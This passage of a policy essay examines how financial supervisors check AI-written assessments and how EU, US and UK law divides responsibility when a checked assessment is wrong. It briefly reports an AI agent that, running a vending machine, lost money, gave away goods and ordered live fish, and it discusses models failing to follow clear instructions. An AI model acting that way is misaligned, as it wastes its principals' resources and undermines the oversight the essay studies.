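That comparison is slightly biased against using AI. For a serious case, the authority might well have asked a second reader and the decision-maker to go through an assessment written by a person too. If so, using AI does not add their 185 minutes, and it saves 145 minutes even with the full check.

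The search time is the least certain figure. Board minutes are harder to read than debt files, and if the search took twice as long, a standard check would leave a saving of only 90 minutes. Checking can also cancel the saving on very short tasks. If an AI saves 20 minutes on a routine note and a light check takes 30, the authority saves time only if it checks just a sample of such notes.

The choice of AI system also affects how many assessments people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other. At those rates, the first system would require 96 more reviews per 1,000 assessments.

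Cutting the time for each check is a risky way to save money. Staff at the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers found that, of 188 rulings for the creditor, 4% should not have been made because the case had serious defects, and 10% involved inconsistencies that should have reduced the award. Time pressure may not explain all of these errors.

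### Matching the check to the consequence

An authority has enough staff to give full checks to the most important AI outputs, but not to all of them. One full check a year for each of the 105 banks in the ECB's 2025 round would take about 800 hours, or half of one person's working year. If the ECB's decisions drew on 51,000 AI outputs a year, as in the earlier illustration, even light checks on all of them would occupy about 16 people, and standard checks would occupy more than 120.

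A full check takes 230 minutes longer than a standard one, which costs about €380 if an hour of staff time costs €100. If the extra work lowers the chance of a serious error by one percentage point, it pays for itself when that error would cause more than €38,000 of harm. A wrong liquidity rating for a bank with €20 billion of deposits could easily cause that much harm, but a clumsy summary of a news article almost never would.

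A workable rule follows from how much harm an error could do, whether the authority could undo it and whether anyone would notice:

- A light check is enough when a mistake would be cheap, reversible and likely to come to light, as with a routine request for information.
- A standard check is the minimum when the output could change a risk score or lead the authority to leave a firm alone.
- A full check is necessary when the output could lead to a measure that is hard to reverse, or could reassure the authority about a firm whose failure would hurt many people.

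If the authority sets the level of checking for each use of AI in advance, the invented bank's liquidity assessment will get a full check even though its draft rating is "low". If a light or standard check finds a serious error, the output gets the next level of check. If the analyst runs out of time, she leaves the assessment unsigned.

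## Who is responsible when a checked assessment is wrong?

Even a full check will sometimes miss an error. Suppose an analyst approves the finding of the AI agent that confused a payment firm with another company of almost the same name. A decision-maker then orders the firm to stop taking new customers, and the firm loses €2 million of business before anyone discovers the mistake.

"Who is responsible?" can mean four things: who should have checked the finding, who must answer for the order, who pays for the lost business, and who makes sure the tool doesn't confuse two companies again. Each question may have a different answer. The analyst did the check, but the authority has to defend the order in court. The firm will probably bear the loss itself, and perhaps only the company that wrote the matching software can fix the tool.

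The table shows roughly how EU law divides these responsibilities for an ordinary supervisory tool. The software supplier is the company that builds the developer's model into a product.

| | Doing the check | Answering for the decision | Paying for harm | Correcting the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests and documents its model, but not the assessment | No | Usually only what its contract promises | Can change the model |
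| Software supplier | Tests its product as far as the contract requires | No | Usually only what its contract promises | Can change the product |
| Authority | Must examine the relevant evidence carefully | Yes, to the courts and to parliament | Yes, but only for serious breaches | Can suspend the tool and must comply if a court annuls a decision |
| Analyst | Checks as the authority instructs | Only to her managers | Almost never | Can report faults |
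| Decision-maker | Must have grounds for the decision | Adopts it on the authority's behalf | Almost never | Can order changes |

### Contesting an ECB decision

The Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation (*Regulation 1024/2013*, 2013) governs the European Central Bank's (ECB's) supervision of banks. Analysts at national authorities help prepare decisions about large banks and must follow the ECB's instructions, but the ECB remains responsible. It is accountable to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments.

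The ECB must let a bank comment before taking a supervisory decision, and it may rely only on objections the bank could comment on. If it has to act urgently to prevent serious damage to the financial system, it can issue a provisional decision and hear the bank afterwards. It must state the reasons for its decisions. The bank can also see the ECB's file, except for confidential information and other parties' business secrets.

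These rights protect a bank fairly well against an invented criticism. If an AI draft contains a false claim that the board never approved a recovery plan, the bank can produce the minutes. But the ECB can treat internal documents as confidential under its procedural rules, so the bank may never see the AI summary that first made an analyst suspicious, or learn that it existed.

A bank that disagrees with a decision has one month to ask the Administrative Board of Review to examine it. The Board consists of five outside experts, who must give their opinion within two months. The decision normally stays in force during the review. The ECB's Supervisory Board must take the opinion into account but isn't bound by it, and may propose the same decision again.

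*Administrative Board of Review*, the ECB's account of that board's first ten years, counts 36 opinions up to August 2024. Seven found the request for review inadmissible. Of the rest, 17 proposed a new decision with the same content, and 12 proposed amending the decision, improving its reasons or withdrawing it. The board proposed changes in about 40% of the 29 cases it examined in full, but it issued fewer than four opinions a year on average.

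The experts have repeatedly told the ECB that the more intrusive a measure is, the fuller its reasons must be. They can also read the table in which the ECB responded to the bank's comments. If an analyst had a language model write those responses, the experts could see any that missed the bank's point.

A bank can also challenge a decision in the EU courts. Judges leave supervisors some discretion, but they check whether the facts are accurate and the evidence is complete, so an omission can be enough to overturn a decision. Suppose a summary leaves out €1 billion of capital a bank has just raised, and the ECB orders it to raise €1 billion. A court could annul the order even though every sentence in the summary was true.

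None of the ten sets of court cases in the ECB's account is about AI, and no challenge to another financial authority's use of AI seems to be widely known. This is only weak evidence that the tools have done no harm, because the Board of Review's opinions are confidential and a bank can't challenge a tool it doesn't know about.

The closest cases concern formulas. In one, national law set a flat charge for banks that broke the limits on large exposures, and the ECB treated the charge as automatic. The EU's General Court annulled the ECB's decision because the ECB had not examined the circumstances of the case. An authority that imposed a measure only because a tool's score crossed a threshold could lose for a similar reason, even if the score was accurate. In another case, described by the legal publisher Chambers, a bank challenged its contribution to the fund for winding up failing banks.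 The EU body that runs the fund lost because it had not adequately explained how it set the annual target. An authority that can't explain a figure has the same problem whether the figure came from a spreadsheet or a language model.

### Decisions about individuals and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person, but not a bank, object to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A parallel regulation gives people the same right against EU institutions, including the ECB.

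The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made it less certain that an authority can avoid the rule on automated decisions by having an analyst sign each one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this argument and held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Noerr notes that the court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.

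The judgment may matter for the ECB's fit-and-proper assessments because a candidate the ECB rejects loses a job, and the SSM Regulation also lets the ECB remove a bank's directors if they no longer meet the requirements. As Machado describes it, the ECB's Heimdall tool produces no score for these cases, so it is probably far from the kind of tool the court had in mind.

A tool that rated each candidate's suitability would be riskier. Suppose it marked 60 of about 1,240 candidates in a year as doubtful, and the ECB rejected 57 of them and nobody else. The tool might be very accurate. But if analysts spent five minutes on each marked candidate and never opened the questionnaires, a court could reasonably find that they had drawn strongly on the rating. To defend itself, the ECB would need records of what the analysts read and why they agreed.

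There is also a good argument that SCHUFA doesn't apply. In that case, one company calculated the score and another used it, so the person could have been left with neither having to explain the result. The ECB would do both, and it already has to give reasons and hear the candidate. A court might therefore look only at whether the analyst really made the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

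### Supervisory tools under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it defines by use. The list of uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes recruitment, individuals' credit scores, law enforcement and the work of courts, but not the supervision of financial firms. A tool that summarises a bank's liquidity documents is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk, however much damage a mistake in its summary could do.

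Tools that assess people are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system that tests would-be pilots' eyesight as high-risk because the results determine who is eligible for the job. A tool that rated would-be bank directors would do something similar. The ECB could reply that it doesn't recruit anybody, because banks select their own directors and it only approves them.

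The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as checking a candidate's professional accreditation against a register. Heimdall's translations would probably qualify even if fit-and-proper assessments were on the list. But a system loses the exemption if it profiles people, which includes evaluating their reliability or behaviour. It would be hard to calculate a suitability score without such profiling.

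Law enforcement is the other uncertain area. The European Commission's draft would leave out tools for administrative work, such as non-punitive tax and customs checks, and would do the same for EU bodies in those fields. Ordinary bank supervision looks similar, although the draft doesn't mention it. Insider trading is less clear, because it can be a crime. In the draft's law enforcement examples, a system that looks for suspicious patterns of transactions is not high-risk unless it uses personal data to assess individuals. An authority that investigates crimes could easily turn a tool that began with anonymous trades into a high-risk one by adding traders' names and histories.

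If a tool is high-risk, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer. The provider must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation, build in logging and write instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. An authority that builds its own tools, as the ECB does, can be both provider and deployer.

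An authority can also become a provider by accident, if it uses a general-purpose chatbot for a listed high-risk purpose. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to help by providing information, and a 2026 amendment added fines for suppliers that don't. But the supplier escapes this duty if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, under the Commission's draft guidance suppliers of multi-purpose systems would have to either rule out such uses consistently in their documents, marketing and contracts, or take on the high-risk duties themselves. Most suppliers will presumably rule them out. An authority that overlooks this exclusion could end up with all of a provider's duties and no right to the supplier's help.

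The European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for listed uses, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The dates that matter most to a financial authority are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers must attend to their staff's knowledge of AI; since July 2026 they need only take measures to support it |
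| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models must document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses begin |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities must comply even if they were in use before December 2027 and have not changed |

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, will also supervise their AI systems, including any high-risk tools at the ECB.

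An authority should not wait for these dates or use the list to decide which of its tools need most care. The legislators were mainly concerned with harm to people's safety and rights. The Act classes a tool that sorts CVs for the authority's own vacancies as high-risk, but not one that helps decide whether a bank with €20 billion of deposits can survive a run.

### Appeals in the United States and the United Kingdom

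In the United States, a 1994 law requires each federal banking agency to have an independent internal appeals process for important examination findings. A bank can appeal against its rating or an examiner's view of its loan losses, even if no formal order follows. The official who hears the appeal must not report to the person who made the finding. If the agency wants to issue a formal order, the bank can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and later go to a federal court. In the euro area, by contrast, a bank that receives an operational letter instead of a formal decision probably cannot appeal to the Board of Review.

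In April 2025, the White House budget office added rules for agencies' own AI in memorandum M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to services, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, keep human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal.

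"Principal basis" is a stricter test than the one most US regulators described to the GAO, because an AI output can be the main reason for a finding without being its only source. But an agency could argue that an ordinary bank rating doesn't affect any of the listed matters. The memorandum is also an instruction to agencies, so a bank probably couldn't sue solely because an agency breached it.

In the UK, the FCA must normally warn a firm and consider its response before taking formal action. The firm can then refer the decision to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court that looks at the evidence afresh and can hear evidence the FCA never saw. In disciplinary cases, the Tribunal decides the right action. In most other cases, including many restrictions on a firm's business, it can dismiss the case or send it back to the FCA with its findings.

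Re-examining the evidence is a good remedy for an AI error. In the payment firm's case, the Tribunal would see the bank statements and the name on them, and the persuasiveness of the agent's draft wouldn't matter. But the FCA can make an urgent restriction take effect immediately, so the firm may lose customers for months before it wins.

All these procedures depend on someone objecting. A bank won't object to a rating that is better than it deserves, and depositors can't object because they don't know the rating. An authority may therefore learn a lot from appeals about its tools' false alarms but almost nothing about the risks the tools miss. If it used appeals to measure a tool's accuracy, it could end up making the tool too lenient.

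### Who pays

A successful appeal usually cancels the decision but doesn't bring compensation for the damage. The ECB must compensate people for harm it causes unlawfully, but a claimant has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects them, actual damage, and a causal link between the two. An honest mistake in a difficult assessment will rarely be enough to win compensation.

UK law protects the FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority and their staff from damages claims over their regulatory work unless they acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, its liquidators therefore had to accuse the Bank of England of deliberate wrongdoing. They dropped the case in 2005, after a trial lasting nearly two years. A firm can also complain to an independent commissioner, who may recommend a payment, but the authority can refuse to make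 it.

In the United States, the government is immune when officials exercise discretion based on policy. The Supreme Court applied this immunity in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), where the former chairman of a savings institution sought $100 million over regulators' involvement in its daily running. The immunity doesn't cover an official who ignores a specific mandatory instruction, which could give an agency a bad incentive to keep its rules for checking AI vague. If the rule says "analysts must open every cited document" and an analyst doesn't, a claimant has an argument that they wouldn't have if the rule said "analysts should exercise appropriate care". Other grounds for immunity might still defeat the claim.

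The Court of Justice held in *Peter Paul* (2004) that the EU banking directives of the time did not give depositors a right to compensation for poor supervision. If an AI summary omits a bank's pledged bonds and the bank fails, shareholders, creditors, large depositors and the deposit guarantee scheme bear the losses.

This protection is defensible because supervisors often have to act on incomplete evidence, and fear of a lawsuit might make them wait until the evidence was overwhelming and the money was gone. But the protection dates from a time when one analyst's mistake usually affected one firm. If a tool makes the same error in assessing 50 firms, none of them is compensated for its losses. An authority could set aside money for voluntary payments when its own tool clearly caused the harm, which would also give it a financial reason to fix the tool.

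The firm could try to sue the developer, but this is difficult in most countries because the two have no contract and the firm has usually lost only money. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product and make its maker liable even without fault. They cover injuries to people and certain damage to their property and data, but not a company's lost business.

### What a developer can do and cannot know

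Only the developer can do some of the work. It can test a model on far more tasks than an authority could, examine how the model behaves before release, and change it. It also knows in advance when it will replace one version with another. If long documents make a model more likely to skip facts, the developer may have known this for months, while an authority has to find out through its own errors.

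The model's developer has never seen the bank or its confidential file. It may know that its model misses 3% of the relevant facts in long documents, but not whether a missing fact is trivial, such as a new canteen, or serious, such as €3 billion of pledged bonds. It also can't know the threshold for action, because whether a liquidity ratio of 124% is comfortable depends on the bank's depositors and on how much risk the authority will accept.

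Good results in a developer's own tests may not carry over to a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had an AI agent run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An authority therefore has to test a tool on its own files, with its own analysts.

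Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what the developer, the supplier and the deployer each know. They call this a problem of many hands, which a duty to disclose information does not fully solve. The payment firm example shows why, since each relevant fact looks harmless on its own and nobody knows all three. The developer knows that its model sometimes confuses similar names, the supplier knows that its software searches for bank statements by name instead of registration number, and the authority knows that it supervises two firms with nearly the same name.

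A contract can bring some of this knowledge together. An authority could require its supplier to disclose known weaknesses, give 60 days' notice before changing the model, keep the old version available while the authority retests, and investigate reported faults by a deadline. It should also forbid the supplier from training models on supervisory files. The authority is less likely to get full compensation, because suppliers commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. For a tool that costs €400,000 a year, a year's fees would cover a fifth of the payment firm's €2 million and a tiny fraction of the losses from a failed bank.

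Confidentiality makes faults harder to repair. If a tool misreads a secret document, the authority usually can't send that document to the supplier. It can instead send an invented one with the same layout and kind of remark, after checking that the tool fails on it too. Confidentiality can also keep evidence from the tool. In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), the three main US bank regulators describe reviewing a bank's most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to their own systems. That protects the bank, but an AI tool on the agency's systems will then summarise a file without some of its most important documents. The authority should list the missing documents at the top of the summary, so the analyst knows what to read elsewhere.

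Dependence on a few suppliers weakens the authority's position further. An authority that would need a year to switch models can't credibly threaten to leave, and a supplier with thousands of larger customers may not negotiate. The supervised banks may use the same model, so a single flawed update could affect both a bank's report and the authority's review of it. To keep some bargaining power, an authority can store its instructions and test cases in a form that works with any model, and run the tests on a rival supplier's model once or twice a year. If no supplier will notify it of model changes, it should use the tool only for work that an analyst would check fully anyway.

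### How the four views would divide responsibility

The law says little about who inside an authority should do what. Each of the four views implies an answer.

| View | Doing the check | Answering for the decision | Correcting the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responsible supervisor checks every material output | The analyst for that firm | The analyst and the decision-maker | The authority's tool builders |
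| Testing the whole system matters more | Independent testers | The decision-maker, with a named owner answering for the tool | The owner |
| Agents prepare work for approval | The approving analyst | Supervisors, through the approver | The team that runs the agents |
| Outside auditors check too | Analysts and testers, with auditors repeating part of their work | The authority, including to its auditors | The authority, on the auditors' recommendations |

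Supporters of all four say little about paying for harm, so the authority's legal protection would leave most losses where they fall.

The views are more compatible than they seem, because each is strongest on a different task. An analyst who knows the bank is the best person to check a particular assessment and explain it. But she is badly placed to correct the tool, since she sees only her own cases and can't change the software. A named owner can correct the tool, but can't explain why one bank's rating is medium. Auditors can find out whether the analyst and the owner did their jobs. Public auditors can also report to parliament, which matters more when courts seldom award damages.

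Agents complicate this because much depends on instructions that someone wrote before the agent started. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers should set an agent's rules, limits and reasons for escalation in advance, then inspect what it did and revise them. It names four places where this can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In financial supervision, specification would fail if a manager forgot to tell the agent to check registration numbers, and translation would fail if a supplier turned a clear instruction into faulty software. Compliance would fail if the model did not follow an instruction that was clear and correctly built in, and inspection would fail if nobody read the logs that showed the mismatch. Identifying which of these happened will usually show who has to correct it, and it will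 often be someone other than the analyst who approved the assessment.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

A serious objection to relying on human review is that it may protect the authority more than the firm. When an assessment is wrong, the authority can point to the analyst's signature, even if she had no real chance of preventing the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because a nominal reviewer absorbs the blame for the people who designed and bought the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

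The objection is right about some arrangements. Suppose an authority gives an analyst 20 AI-written assessments a week, each of which needs a standard check of 230 minutes. Checking them all would take her nearly 77 hours, and in a 37.5-hour week she can finish only nine. If she returns all 20 signed, she has signed at least 11 without completing the standard check, and the manager who set the quota could have worked that out beforehand.

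Human review can be genuine, and analysts can be at fault when a checked assessment is wrong. If an analyst has a free afternoon and a link to the audit report but signs without opening it, the fault is largely hers. Blaming an analyst is fair only if she had enough time, access and authority to do the checks she signed for.

A reviewer has enough time if her workload lets her complete the required level of check on every assessment, including the occasional one that takes twice as long as planned. An authority can test this by dividing her working hours by the time per check recorded in its logs.

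A reviewer needs access to the documents the tool cites, the ones it didn't cite, a list of those it couldn't read, and the tool's known error rates and weak points. If the testers know that the tool often skips annexes and nobody tells her, it isn't fair to blame her for trusting it about an annex. If an AI agent did the work, she also needs a readable log of what it searched and matched. She must be able to reach a specialist when a question is outside her field.

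The reviewer must be able to change the assessment, refuse to sign it and hold up the decision without asking the tool's owner. Disagreeing with the tool should also be no harder than agreeing with it. If she can approve with one click but needs a two-page memo and a manager's consent to overrule the tool, the supervisory authority is signalling that it wants her to approve. It could instead require a short written reason in both cases.

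An authority that meets these conditions still has to judge whether a particular miss was careless. People who already know where the error was tend to find it obvious. Safety investigators guard against this by asking whether a competent colleague in the same position would have done the same. An authority could test this by giving ten analysts who don't know what happened the same file, summary and amount of time. If only two notice the pledged bonds, the process is probably at fault. If nine do, the original analyst should explain why she missed them. Ten analysts give only a rough answer, so a result of five or six shouldn't count against her.

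When the analyst isn't to blame for a wrong assessment, someone must still answer for it. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever could have taken precautions beforehand owes an explanation, even if they weren't careless. For a supervisory tool, that would be the senior official who approved its use and set its limits, staffing and level of checking. The FCA already publishes what each of its senior managers is responsible for, and it could add its important AI tools to those statements.

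Explaining an error is easy if nothing has to change afterwards, so the official should also have to show what the authority corrected. In the payment firm's case, the authority would lift the order, tell the firm what went wrong and remove the false finding from its file. The supplier would change the software to match companies by registration number. The authority would then rerun every past match that relied on names alone, because other firms may have the same mistake in their files without knowing it.
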